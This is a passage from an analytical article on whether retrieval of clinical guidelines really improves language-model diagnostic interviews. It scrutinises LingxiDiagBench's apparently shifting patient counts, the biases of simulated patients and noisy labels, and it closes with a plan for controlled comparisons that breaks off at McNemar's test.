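The other seven models gained an average of 4.6 points from retrieval on synthetic patients. Baichuan-M3-235B did only free-form interviews with real-record patients, and Xu and colleagues report no real-record interviews for the other six. Privacy may be the reason, since several of these models run only on their developers' servers. The real-record comparison therefore leaves out the models with the large gains.

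The next table lists all 13 models by their gain. The fifth column is an inference from the published percentages, explained below.

| Model | Phased | With retrieval | Gain | Patients in two-class task, without and with retrieval | Gain on real-record patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 29.5 | 39.3 | +9.8 | 44, 52 | – |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 37.9 | 45.4 | +7.5 | 44, 52 | – |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 36.4 | 42.7 | +6.3 | 44, 52 | – |
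| Gemini-3-Flash | 35.0 | 40.2 | +5.2 | 44, 52 | – |
| GPT-5-Mini | 35.6 | 37.7 | +2.1 | 44, 52 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.1 | 40.9 | +1.8 | 52, 52 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.2 | 42.4 | +1.2 | 52, 52 | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.3 | 35.3 | +1.0 | 52, 52 | +1.3 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 35.3 | 35.9 | +0.6 | 52, 52 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.9 | 31.4 | +0.5 | 52, 52 | +1.7 |
| Baichuan-M3-235B | 38.2 | 38.3 | +0.1 | 52, 52 | – |
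| Qwen3-4B | 34.2 | 33.4 | −0.8 | 52, 52 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9 | 30.3 | −1.6 | 52, 52 | −2.7 |

The results tables don't give the number of patients, but it can be estimated from the accuracy figures. In the 4- and 12-class tasks, nearly all of these are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 patients, since each patient would then change the accuracy by half a point.

The two-class group is smaller because it leaves out patients with both disorders or with neither. Kimi-K2-Thinking's scores with and without retrieval come from different groups. Its 77.3% in the phased interview is 34 out of 44 and matches no whole number out of 52, while its 90.4% with retrieval is 47 out of 52 and matches no whole number out of 44. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini show the same change. GPT-5-Mini's 75.0% could be 33 out of 44 or 39 out of 52, but its macro-F1 of 65.6 fits only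 the group of 44.

These five models' scores also fit a group of 44 patients in the free-form and symptom-tree interviews, while the other eight models' scores fit 52 patients throughout. The five models whose group changed had the five largest gains, averaging 6.2 points, compared with 0.35 for the other eight.

This could have happened because some interviews failed and left patients without a diagnosis, but it would be odd for five different models to lose exactly eight patients under each of three strategies. Xu and colleagues may instead have changed the rule for who counts as having only depression or only anxiety. Or they may have run the five models on one set of 200 patients without retrieval and on another set with it, in which case some or all of the gain could come from the second set being easier to diagnose.

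If the 44 patients are among the 52, at least some of the improvement is real. Even if Kimi-K2-Thinking diagnosed all eight additional patients correctly, it would still have been right for 39 of the original 44 with retrieval, compared with 34 without. The same calculation gives at least three more correct diagnoses for Claude, two each for Grok and Gemini, and one for GPT-5-Mini. If the two groups contain different patients, this calculation does not apply.

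The two-class task also accounts for only about 1.9 points of the five models' 6.2-point gain. The rest comes from the four- and 12-class tasks, which appear to have 200 patients in both conditions, so the change from 44 to 52 patients can't explain the whole gain by itself. That change matters mostly because it raises the possibility that the 200 patients also differ between conditions.

Another possible explanation is that stronger models make better use of guidelines, since several of the five are fairly strong. But DeepSeek-V3.2, which had the highest phased score and kept the same group size, gained only 1.2 points. Baichuan-M3-235B, another large model with an unchanged group, gained 0.1. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the lowest phased score of all 13 models, below even the tiny Qwen3-1.7B, although GPT-4o gave its phased interviews the second-highest quality rating. Retrieval raised Kimi-K2-Thinking's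 composite score by 9.8 points but its quality rating by only 0.07. Just over half of the 9.8-point gain made up for the 5.0 points the model had lost in moving from free-form to phased interviewing.

These inferences rest on rounded percentages, and a list of the patients in each run would confirm or refute them. Xu and colleagues posted the paper on 10 February 2026 and revised it the next day. Xu published a summary in June, after the KDD data-mining conference had accepted the paper. The summary repeats the top synthetic scores and the gain of about 5% but omits the group sizes.

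### How many patients make a difference

Even with identical patients, groups this small leave a lot of room for chance. The best 12-class accuracy on synthetic patients was 28.5%, or 57 out of 200. An approximate 95% interval for a share p measured on n patients is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.285 and n = 200, the margin of error is 6.3 points, so the interval runs from about 22% to 35%. It includes the best accuracies for the free-form (25.5%), symptom-tree (26.0%) and phased (24.0%) interviews.

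The two-class results are even less certain. With retrieval, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 88.5% (46 of 52 patients) to 92.3% (48 of 52), one of the benchmark's headline results. A more accurate method for small groups gives 95% intervals of about 77% to 95% without retrieval and 82% to 97% with it. The two-patient difference accounts for about 0.8 of the 1.2 points that DeepSeek-V3.2 gained on the composite.

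High accuracy on the two-class task is also less impressive than it looks. The published F1 scores are consistent with 40 of the 52 patients having the same diagnosis, presumably depression. A program that gave everyone that diagnosis would be right 76.9% of the time. Three of the 13 models scored 78.8% in one of their synthetic runs, which is only one more correct diagnosis. Their macro-F1 in those runs was just 57.2, which means they had very little ability to recognise the less common disorder.

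The scores on the real records are consistent with a test set of 80 patients, 60 of whom had the same diagnosis, so giving every patient that diagnosis would score 75%. With retrieval, Qwen3-8B scored 72.5% and Qwen3-32B scored 73.8%, both below that baseline.

A few changes are too large to dismiss this way. Grok-4.1-Fast's accuracy on the four-class task rose from 30.0% to 43.0%, or from 60 correct diagnoses to 86. If the patients were equally difficult in both runs, a change that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, even after allowing for it being the largest four-class gain among 13 models. But this is one of the results for which the patients may have changed between runs.

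The composite has no published margin of error. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests a margin of at least four points either way for a single score. The margin for a change between two scores would be narrower if both came from the same patients, because differences in how hard the patients are to diagnose would largely cancel out, but calculating it requires each patient's results. The changes of one or two points in most rows could easily be noise, as could the symptom tree's 2.8-point lead over retrieval for GPT-OSS-20B on real-record patients.

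### Different scoring for the two kinds of patient

Accuracy on 12-class diagnosis reaches 28.5% for synthetic patients and 47.0% for patients from real records. Xu and colleagues cite the 47.0% as part of their evidence that real cases are easier, but the two figures probably don't measure the same thing.

In the synthetic table, 12-class accuracy is lower than top-1 accuracy in every row, as expected under strict scoring when some patients have two diagnoses. For example, Qwen3-8B has a 12-class accuracy of 0.5% and a top-1 accuracy of 28.0% in the phased interview. In the real-record table, the two accuracies are equal in all 25 rows. Either the program compared only the first diagnosis, or each patient and each answer had been reduced to one diagnosis.

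The real patients don't explain the difference. When the same models diagnosed from finished transcripts of the real consultations, most of them, including Qwen3-8B, had a large gap between accuracy and top-1 accuracy.

A fairer comparison uses top-1 accuracy for both groups. The best result is then 37.5% on synthetic patients and 47.0% on real-record patients, a difference of 9.5 points instead of 18.5. The change in scoring also inflates the real-record composites. For Qwen3-8B in the phased interview, accuracy goes from 0.5% to 41.5%, which adds 4.1 points to the composite. This is about a third of the 12.6-point increase from its synthetic composite to its real-record one.

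This doesn't directly distort the retrieval gain within either table, because the runs with and without retrieval seem to use the same scoring. But a gain of one composite point may represent different improvements on the two kinds of patient. Top-1 accuracy avoids most of this problem, and the six shared models gained 0.7 points in top-1 accuracy on synthetic patients and 0.8 on real-record patients.

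### What else changes when retrieval is on

According to the public leaderboard for LingxiDiagBench, the retrieval track differs from the phased track in that the system searches a PDF of clinical guidelines and the model writes out its reasoning between turns. If the published results came from the same set-up, a gain could come from the reasoning instead of the guidelines. This is plausible because Li and colleagues found that their own system lost more accuracy without written reasoning than without its knowledge store. A phased interview with the reasoning but no search would separate the two effects, but Xu and colleagues report no such run.

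The program expects the model's reasoning between particular markers. According to the leaderboard's documentation, a model that can't produce them "will degrade silently to free-form behavior". Its result would still count as a retrieval result. For the six shared models, free-form interviews scored lower than phased ones on synthetic patients and slightly higher on real-record patients. Undetected failures would therefore hide some of the gain from retrieval on synthetic patients and could exaggerate it on real-record patients.

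It isn't clear whether this happened in the published runs. On the real-record patients, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with retrieval had interview-quality ratings of 3.27 and 3.10. These were close to their phased ratings of 3.15 and 3.07 and well below their free-form ratings of 3.76, which suggests they followed the phases. On synthetic patients, Qwen3-4B's rating fell from 3.33 to 3.05 with retrieval, almost the same as its free-form rating of 3.01, so some of those interviews may have reverted to free-form questioning. The drop could also have happened because a small model interviews worse when it has more text to read.

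The synthetic validation records are public, but the real records and a hidden set of test patients stay on the benchmark's own servers. This protects the patients and keeps the test answers out of other models' training data, but outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on real records without the benchmark team's help.

### Are the real cases more typical?

Xu and colleagues' explanation is that real patients have more typical symptoms. They don't report measuring how typical the symptoms are, and the two-class scores don't fit the explanation well. It is plausible at first sight because a clear case of depression should be easier to diagnose than an odd mixture of symptoms drawn from a graph, leaving less for a guideline to add.

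Models told depression from anxiety about as accurately in real-record patients as in synthetic ones. If the real patients had more typical symptoms, the models should have done better on them. For the six shared models, average two-class accuracy was 81.1% on synthetic patients and 81.9% on real-record patients in the free-form interview, and 82.1% and 80.0% in the phased interview. Real cases were clearly easier only in the four- and 12-class tasks, which include patients with both disorders or with neither.

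A different mix of patients could produce that pattern. The two-class group contains 80 of the 200 patients with real records and 52 of the 200 synthetic patients, a difference that would rarely arise by chance if the two tests had the same mix. The collections match in their main diagnoses, but they may differ in how often patients have both depression and anxiety, or in how Xu and colleagues selected the test cases.

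Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 60% of patients who have only depression or only anxiety and 15% of everyone else. Its four-class accuracy would be about 27% with 52 patients in the easier group and 33% with 80. The model would seem to do six points better on real patients even though it was no better with either group. The actual difference in the phased interview was 11 points for the six shared models, so if these invented rates are near the truth, the mix of patients could explain about half of that difference.

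The real-record patients' more typical symptoms may account for some of the rest. If so, retrieval should help with the synthetic patients, whose symptoms are less typical. But for the six models tested on both kinds of patient, the gain on synthetic patients was at most 0.7 points. A stronger model might gain a lot on synthetic patients and nothing on real-record ones, as Xu and colleagues suggest, but they haven't reported real-record interviews with retrieval for any of the models that seemed to gain most.

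## Why synthetic and real patients can give different answers

In LingxiDiagBench, the six models that interviewed both synthetic and real patients gained almost nothing from retrieval with either. Other models and test sets could still show a difference, and there are several reasons to expect one. Patients who are easier to diagnose don't necessarily change the gain from retrieval, because they can raise scores equally with and without it.

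### Patients written from the searched text

The clearest evidence comes from MRD-RAG's original tests, which used four sets of cases. For two sets, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write patient cases from the disease information they had collected, and doctors then removed cases that didn't fit the named disease. The other two sets come from public benchmarks and consist of the 74 complex cases in CMB-Clin and 100 random cases from TCM-SD, which covers traditional Chinese medicine. The table shows average scores across four models, as rated by GPT-4o-mini on a scale of 1 to 5.

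| Test set | Right disease ranked first | Right disease in top ten | Score without retrieval | Gain with MRD-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 609 invented cases, modern medicine | 32% | 69% | 2.8 | +0.99 |
| 130 invented cases, traditional medicine | 59% | 91% | 3.3 | +0.96 |
| CMB-Clin, modern medicine | 14% | 43% | 3.0 | +0.47 |
| TCM-SD, traditional medicine | 2% | 24% | 3.1 | +0.03 |

Retrieval improved results about twice as much on the invented modern cases as on CMB-Clin, and it barely improved them on TCM-SD. One of the four models, Qwen2-72B, did slightly worse on TCM-SD with retrieval than without it.

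Naming may explain some of the difference in hits between the invented and public cases. Chen and colleagues counted a hit only when the disease names matched, and the invented cases took their names from the store, while a public case might use a different name for the same disease. Gaps in the store explain little, because even when a CMB-Clin disease was in the store, the search put it in the top ten less than half the time. Room for improvement doesn't explain the difference in gains, because the invented traditional cases had the highest starting score and still gained almost a full point.

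The method also helps somewhat on the public CMB-Clin cases, which were not written from the encyclopedia pages. Searching the pseudo medical histories instead of the encyclopedia text raised the average score on these cases by 0.30 points, compared with 0.53 on the invented modern cases.

Chen and colleagues don't say whether the public cases describe real patients, so the comparison is between cases written from the searched text and cases written from something else. That difference may matter more than whether the patients are real. A synthetic patient based on an unrelated textbook could be as hard to match to the searched text as a real one.

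Doctors who compared the dialogues also preferred MRD-RAG to the plain model. In modern medicine, they preferred MRD-RAG for an average of 59 of the 100 patients and the plain model for 31.5. But those dialogues came from both the invented cases and CMB-Clin. If Chen and colleagues sampled the two sets in proportion to their sizes, about 89 of the 100 patients were invented.

Something similar can happen without a search. In *From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues*, Wan, Luo and colleagues (2025) simulated interviews with patients who had several psychiatric disorders. The doctor model's questions follow a structured interview guide based on DSM-5, and the simulated patient checks its answers against a graph of diseases and symptoms drawn from the same guide. This system got every diagnosis right for 31% of patients, compared with 22% for Qwen2.5-72B without the guide. Asking about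 the right criteria probably helped, but the doctor and patient's use of the same guide may have helped too.

### Regularities that a generator leaves behind

A program that generates thousands of synthetic patients tends to repeat itself, and a method that learns from examples can exploit the repetition. One way to check for this is to test how well a very simple method does. Xu and colleagues included logistic regression on word counts in the static tests of LingxiDiagBench. This method uses labelled dialogues to learn a weight for each word under each diagnosis, then adds up the weights without interpreting the sentences.

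| Overall score in the static tests | Synthetic dialogues | Real transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts with logistic regression | 0.533 | 0.491 |
| Best language model | 0.521 | 0.548 |
| Average of five language models tested on both | 0.472 | 0.535 |

The average leaves out GPT-OSS-20B, whose accuracy on the 12-class task fell from 26% on synthetic dialogues to 5% on real ones. A drop that large looks more like a failure to answer in the required format than poor diagnosis.

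The word counter beat all 13 language models on synthetic dialogues but lost to five of the six tested on real transcripts. This suggests that the synthetic dialogues contain word patterns that reveal the diagnosis, which would be unsurprising because Qwen3-32B played the doctor in all of them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the word counter may have done worse on real transcripts simply for lack of training data. It could learn from as many as 14,000 synthetic dialogues, but there are only 1,709 real cases in total. The reversal also owes more to the language models, which scored 0.063 higher on real transcripts, than to the word counter, which scored 0.042 lower. On macro-F1 for the 12-class task, the word counter did almost as well on real transcripts (0.275) as on synthetic ones (0.295). Some of what it learned was therefore probably about how Shanghai psychiatrists assign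 diagnoses, which the language models could not learn because they received no labelled examples.

The evidence of regularities is stronger for DDXPlus, the synthetic collection on which Zhao and colleagues tested MedRAG. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) combined DDXPlus records into patients with one to four conditions each. Logistic regression on the full record recovered the complete set of conditions for 79% to 99% of patients, depending on the number of conditions. The best of six recent language models recovered the complete set for 26% of patients overall, and for 76% of those with a single condition. The findings in these records evidently determine the diagnosis, but by rules that language models haven't fully learned.

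A model that retrieves past cases from the same generator as the test patients, as MedRAG did for DDXPlus, can pick up the generator's rules from those cases. Clinical guidelines would convey these rules only where the generator happened to follow the guidelines. The rules should therefore inflate the gain from retrieving cases on synthetic patients, and have much less effect on the gain from retrieving diagnostic criteria.

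A matching store can also help with real patients, as it did with MedRAG's pain patients in Singapore. Zhao and colleagues also standardised the disease names in each dataset by grouping similar names and giving each group its most common one. Neither test shows how well the system would work with a store from somewhere else.

### Patients who answer too well

Simulated patients also behave differently from real ones. Xu and colleagues noticed that language models playing patients gave long, polished replies that disclosed all their symptoms at once. This makes a search easier, because the first query can include every symptom and polished wording is closer to the clinical language of most knowledge stores.

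Whether this makes retrieval more helpful depends on how the system uses the retrieved text. If the model reads the retrieved descriptions when it makes the diagnosis, better matches should help. In LingxiDiagBench, retrieval can affect only the questions the system asks, and a talkative patient leaves fewer useful questions to ask.

Xu and colleagues told their simulator to answer briefly and volunteer nothing, and set its reply lengths to follow the pattern in real consultations. Three language models rated the replies on six qualities, from 1 to 5. The simulator used in the benchmark averaged 4.67, compared with 4.30 for real patients.

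A simulated patient can't be more like a real patient than real patients are, so the ratings must partly measure something other than realism. Xu and colleagues suggest that real patients lost points because the recorded conversations didn't always match the medical records, which could explain their lower ratings for accuracy and honesty. But real patients also scored lower on brevity, volunteering information, emotional restraint and plain language, which the judges rated without seeing the record.

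The instructions to the judges are a more likely explanation. They describe real psychiatric patients as answering in a few words or a sentence or two, and they list replies of 30 or more characters as a sign of AI. Wan and colleagues found that patient replies in real dialogues from a psychiatric hospital averaged 35.8 Chinese characters, so an ordinary real reply could lose points for length.

The largest of these four differences was in volunteering information, where real patients scored 4.11 and the simulator 4.62. Real patients apparently mention more without being asked. If some of what they mention is decisive, the simulator makes questions seem more valuable than they are with real patients and may exaggerate the benefit of guidelines that suggest good questions.

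The simulator's prompt also includes the diagnosis, since it opens with the patient's age, sex and disorder. The simulated patient must answer from the record but may add "brief reasonable interpretation" that fits the diagnosis. The accuracy judges were told not to deduct points for such additions, so the simulator's high accuracy rating (4.92) doesn't rule them out.

Suppose the record of the woman with low mood doesn't mention her past sleep, and the simulator's prompt includes her diagnosis of bipolar disorder. The simulator may well describe nights of little sleep when asked about them, because they are typical of the disorder. Its answers then resemble the guideline more closely than the record justifies. This helps a model that reads the guideline, but it also helps one that learned the same description in training, so the effect on the gain from retrieval is hard to predict. If the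 simulator named the disorder, both versions would get the diagnosis right and the gain would disappear.

A simulated patient can also agree too readily. In early experiments, Wan and colleagues' simulated patient tended to confirm every symptom the doctor asked about, including symptoms missing from its record. This could make retrieval harmful. A model that asks about the retrieved criteria for depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder would get "yes" to nearly every question and diagnose all three.

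Wan and colleagues corrected this by making the patient answer "no" whenever a symptom is absent from the record or contradicts the provisional diagnosis. This may overcorrect, because every question about a criterion now gets a clear answer that agrees with the diagnosis, whereas a real person with depression might remember a few unusually energetic days and hesitate. Clear answers make retrieved criteria look more useful than they would be with real patients.

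### Can psychiatrists tell the difference?

Wan and colleagues also asked five psychiatrists to judge whether short excerpts were real or AI-generated. The excerpts included ten from real consultations, ten from the researchers' own collection of synthetic dialogues (PsyCoTalk), and ten from MDD-5k.

| Source | Realism score (out of 10) | Average patient reply, in Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|
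| Real consultations | 6 | 35.8 |
| PsyCoTalk | 5 | 43.5 |
| MDD-5k | 1 | 162.8 |

The difference between real consultations and PsyCoTalk means very little with only ten excerpts from each source. MDD-5k scored much lower, which Wan and colleagues attribute to templated and repetitive replies.

Li and colleagues used MDD-5k both for the human ratings of MRD-RAG's questions and for the test on finished dialogues. A reply of 160 characters gives a search much more text to match than one of 36, so these results may overstate how much retrieval helps with real patients.

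A simulated patient could pass such a test and still be unrealistic in ways that matter. The excerpts were only two turns long, which is enough to judge how a patient talks but not whether the symptoms would occur together in one person.

In *MTDiag*, Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) try to make the simulated patient's wording natural without letting the simulator invent symptoms. Before the interview, a language model trained on messages people sent to ChatGPT writes the patient's possible replies, based on the facts of the case. During the interview, a second model can only choose among these replies. This prevents the patient from improvising textbook symptoms, but unanticipated questions may get poor answers.

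Their collection also shows that synthetic patients can be harder to match than real ones. Its DDXPlus patients open with a finding that the original program picked at random. A synthetic patient with pneumonia might therefore start with a minor ache, whereas a real patient would more likely complain of breathlessness. A search based on that first message would probably return the wrong diseases, which would reduce the benefit of retrieval for synthetic patients.

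### What a chart leaves out

In DDXPlus, any finding missing from a patient's list counts as absent, so every question about a symptom has a definite answer. In a real chart, a missing symptom may mean that the patient didn't have it, that the clinician didn't ask, or that nobody wrote down the answer.

Gaps in real patients' records should reduce the benefit of retrieval, sometimes by a lot. A guideline might reasonably prompt the model to ask the woman about past mania. If her chart doesn't mention mania, a simulator that follows its instructions answers that it isn't sure, and the model uses up a turn and gains no information. A model without retrieval that asks about her appetite may get a usable answer. The loss should be greatest when retrieval leads to questions that the original clinician didn't ask.

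Researchers who build test sets usually remove the messiest records. *MentalSeek-Dx* introduces a test set of 712 real psychiatric records that excludes patients with incomplete examinations, uncertain conclusions or more than one disorder. Chouayfati and colleagues dropped 60,862 emergency visits because they had no usable diagnosis code. These were about 45% of the visits that had passed the earlier filters and ended with the patient being sent home.

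For patients admitted to hospital, Chouayfati and colleagues kept only cases in which a final diagnosis matched one of the emergency department's first diagnoses. They reasoned that a model shouldn't have to find something the emergency doctors couldn't see, but acknowledge that this rule may favour the model. The rule also removes patients whose disease the doctors initially overlooked. Some needed tests that only a hospital could do, but others may have had a disease nobody thought of, and reminding the model of overlooked diseases is one of the main ways retrieval could help. Real records filtered this way may therefore understate the benefit of retrieval.

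### Patients with two disorders

Excluding patients with several disorders makes the right answer clearer, but it leaves out many psychiatric patients. Wan and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which 67% of people with a primary diagnosis of depression also had an anxiety disorder at the time.

Kesmen and colleagues found that recent models do poorly with patients who have several conditions, at least in simulation. When GPT-5.6 interviewed DDXPlus patients, it named exactly the right set of conditions for 27% of those with one condition, 6% of those with two and none of those with three or four. It tended to settle on the disease suggested by the opening complaint and keep asking about that. It usually found a second disease only when a finding it already had pointed to it. Asking more questions mostly added wrong diagnoses.

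The models had a list of all the candidate conditions throughout, so reminding them that a disease exists doesn't seem to be enough. Kesmen and colleagues didn't test retrieval, but their results suggest how it could go wrong. If a patient with depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder talks first about low mood, a search on those words will probably return several mood disorders. The model then reads more about the disease it was already considering. But if a retrieved description happens to mention compulsions, it could help by prompting the model to ask about them.

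Real patients with two diseases should benefit less from a search that returns only close matches. A test in which each synthetic patient has only one disease would miss this problem.

### When following the criteria lowers the score

Even if the interview goes well and the model knows everything relevant, its score still depends on which diagnosis the test counts as correct. In a typical synthetic case, the generator starts with a disease and gives the patient matching symptoms, so the diagnosis is true by construction. In a real patient's chart, the diagnosis is a clinician's judgement, made with limited time and information and recorded as a code.

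Some codes describe the state of the investigation more than the patient's illness. The 12 categories in LingxiDiagBench include counselling, which isn't a disorder, and "unspecified mood disorder", for patients who seem to have a mood disorder when their doctors don't yet know enough to name the type. Two clinicians could agree about a patient's symptoms and still choose different codes, because one prefers to wait before naming a disease. A model that reads the criteria for depression may correctly find that the patient meets them and answer "depressive episode", but get no credit because the clinician recorded the unspecified code.

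Mixed cases pose a similar problem. In the four-class task, the model should answer "mixed" either when depression and anxiety are both clearly present or when neither is severe enough for its own diagnosis. Strict use of the criteria would separate these two groups.

Random errors in the labels make a gain look smaller without reversing it. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, a share q of the labels is right, and the errors in the labels have nothing to do with the model's errors. A model with true accuracy a then agrees with the labels at a rate of

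agreement = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q).

The second term covers patients for whom the model and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. It follows that

measured gain = (2q − 1) × true gain.

If 90% of the labels are right, a true gain of 5 points shows up as 4.

Systematic errors are worse because they can make a gain look like a loss. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 80 have depression and 20 meet the criteria for bipolar disorder. The clinic recognised only the eight most obvious bipolar cases and recorded the other 12 as depression. A model without retrieval identifies the same eight. With retrieved criteria, it checks every patient for past mania and identifies 16.

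| Measured against | Plain model | With criteria | Retrieval gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart diagnoses | 100% | 92% | −8 points |
| Careful diagnosis by the criteria | 88% | 96% | +8 points |

The model has improved by eight points, but scoring it against the charts would suggest that retrieval made it worse. The example is extreme, since no model reproduces a clinic's mistakes perfectly. Still, a negative result on real records is ambiguous until someone checks the patients on whom the model and the chart disagree.

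This problem could also affect synthetic patients. Xu and colleagues took the patterns in their synthetic records from the Shanghai charts, so that hospital's diagnostic habits could have carried over. Label errors are therefore less likely to explain a difference between the two halves of LingxiDiagBench than to explain one between, for example, Chen and colleagues' invented patients and a hospital's records.

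### Better labels, and what they favour

One remedy is to have specialists diagnose the patients again. For the 712 records in *MentalSeek-Dx*, two senior psychiatrists independently chose a diagnosis for each patient according to ICD-11, the current edition of the World Health Organization's classification, and settled disagreements by discussion. The paper reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

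κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of patients on whom the psychiatrists agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two psychiatrists agreed on 84% of patients and chance would give 20%, kappa would be 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.8. The study reports a kappa above 0.8, which is high, although leaving out uncertain and mixed cases must have made agreement easier.

Even with these cleaner records, Claude Sonnet 4.5 put 81% of patients in the right broad category but named the right disorder for only 60%, so criteria could still improve many of the diagnoses.

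Because the psychiatrists followed ICD-11, the diagnoses of a model that retrieves ICD-11 criteria should match their labels more often than they match the original chart diagnoses. Judging the model by those labels seems fair if the aim is to follow ICD-11, but a closer match doesn't show that patients would be better off. If a hospital used the same system, the model's diagnoses might also differ from those of the hospital's own doctors more than before.

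The same work also shows how real records can become partly synthetic. To train its own model, the team had DeepSeek-R1 choose a diagnosis for each of 15,000 real clinical cases and rewrite the case to fit the criteria for that diagnosis. The team used these cases only for training, and the 712 test records are separate. If someone tested a system on such rewritten cases, retrieving the criteria would look very effective, even though every case began with a real patient.

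Emergency records have labels of uneven quality. In Chouayfati and colleagues' collection, the reference answer for the 49,440 patients who went home from the emergency department is the emergency doctor's preliminary diagnosis. For the 18,906 admitted patients, it is the diagnosis at discharge, made after further tests. The collection marks each case's label type, so researchers can check whether a retrieval gain persists among admitted patients, whose diagnoses are more reliable.

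### From simulated patients to people

Even with real records, a language model answers in the patient's place. Chouayfati and colleagues draw on research about medical consultations to describe how real patients differ from the model. Patients misunderstand questions, forget symptoms and describe them vaguely, and some resist a diagnosis. The paper also cites a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health rated up to 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, and changed its advice when patients played down their symptoms.

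Vague patient descriptions would probably make searches miss relevant information more often. They also give the model more reason to ask specific questions, which it can base on retrieved criteria. With live patients, retrieval at the start of a conversation could therefore work worse than in simulation, while retrieval a few turns later could work better.

Real patients may also not finish a long interview. A simulated patient will answer 25 questions as readily as five, but a person who feels low and can hardly get out of bed may give up halfway. If retrieved guidelines make an interview longer, results from simulated patients will reflect the extra information but not the dropouts. Chouayfati and colleagues also point out that ordinary users don't write careful instructions telling a chatbot to act as a doctor. They just start typing, sometimes in a conversation that already contains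 unrelated material, and a search that uses the whole conversation would include that material.

Brodeur and colleagues' Boston study suggests that people can complete such an interview, but it evaluated AMIE as a whole, so it doesn't show how much any lookup contributed. The study didn't cover psychiatric interviews, which may be harder because patients have to recognise an experience as a symptom before they can report it. Someone who remembers a week of boundless energy as the best week of the year may answer "no" to a question about mania, even if the system has retrieved the right guideline.

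## How to check a claimed gain from retrieval

Most of the gains described so far could have explanations other than retrieval, such as different patients, extra written reasoning or a knowledge store that resembled the test cases. A team can rule out many of these by planning the comparison before the first interview. The basic test is to run the same model on the same patients with and without retrieval, then count how many diagnoses change from wrong to right and how many change from right to wrong.

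### Changing only the retrieval

The runs with and without retrieval should use the same model version, settings and simulated patients, and their prompts should differ only where they mention the retrieved text. If the model writes out its reasoning before each question in one run, it should do so in the other. Both runs should count every patient, with a crashed interview scored as a wrong diagnosis. Unequal totals, like the apparent 44 and 52 patients in LingxiDiagBench, are a warning sign.

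A step limit can also favour the version without retrieval if each search uses a step that could have gone to a question or test. In *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), models question simulated patients and order tests in 333 tasks written with clinicians, and each question or tool call uses one of 32 steps. Removing the limit on a subset of 50 tasks raised the share that GPT-6-astra completed without any fault from 28% to 36%, but that is a difference of only four tasks and may be chance. It is fairer to limit the number of questions and not count searches.

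The team then has to confirm that retrieval ran. By logging each query, the entries returned and the exact prompt the model received, the team could find failed searches, including the silent fallback that LingxiDiagBench's documentation warns about, and calculate the hit rate. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of retrieval in health care and found that only 47 evaluated the search separately. In the other 110, a reader can't easily tell whether a disappointing result came from a poor search or from the model using good text poorly.

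Running the model twice on the same cases without retrieval shows how many diagnoses change by chance. If 30 of 200 change between those runs, then 34 changes after adding retrieval are mostly noise.

### Three controls

If the score rises, three more runs can help explain why.

| Control | If it does as well as retrieval | If it does no better than the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Random text of equal length | The gain comes from the longer prompt, its format or a general reminder to consider other diseases | The text has to be relevant |
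| The correct disease entry, supplied by hand | The search is already good enough | The model already knew the content or can't use it |
| Retrieval only at the final diagnosis | The text helps the model interpret the answers | The gain depends on using the text during the interview |

Random text used as a control should come from the same store and have the same format as the retrieved text, so that only its relevance changes. Li and colleagues ran a version of this control when they gave MIND random entries from its bank.

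The correct entry can't be supplied alone, because that would give the answer away. One solution is to keep the search results and, whenever they miss the patient's disease, replace the lowest-ranked entry with the correct one and shuffle the list. For the woman with two months of low mood, the model would then receive the entry on bipolar disorder alongside those on depression and thyroid disease. If the model does much better with these lists than with ordinary retrieval, the search is the weak point, but if it does no better, improving the search would not help.

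*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test the interview and the diagnosis separately. It compares an interviewing agent and a diagnosing agent, both able to look up disorders in ICD-11, with plainly prompted versions of the same model. Each interviewer produced one transcript per patient, and both diagnosers read every transcript. The table shows how often each pairing of interviewer and diagnoser ranked the right disorder first for 53 simulated patients.

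| Model | Plain for both | Agent diagnoses only | Agent interviews only | Agent for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.6% | 75.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3% | 71.7% | 64.2% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.2% | 67.9% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.2% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 75.5% |

For three of the models, the interview accounts for all or nearly all of the improvement. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the diagnosing stage matters more. This test doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the interviewing agent also had a private notepad and 60 guidance notes written by experts, and the diagnosing agent had to fill in a structured report. Each patient accounts for 1.9 points, so some of the differences amount to very few patients. But it would be easy to repeat the design with retrieval as the only change, and doing so would also help settle whether MRD-RAG mainly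 improves the interpretation of answers.

In another useful run, the model writes down from memory the criteria for the diagnoses it considers most likely before answering each question. If this works as well as retrieval, a hospital could avoid maintaining a store of disease information.

### Could a 3-point gain be chance?

Suppose retrieval changes 34 diagnoses in a test with 200 patients. Twenty wrong diagnoses become right and 14 right ones become wrong, so the system diagnoses 6 more patients correctly and accuracy rises by 3 percentage points.

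The 166 patients whose results stayed the same say nothing about which version is better. If retrieval made no difference, each of the 34 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how surprising the split would then be. With b changes from wrong to right and c from right to wrong,

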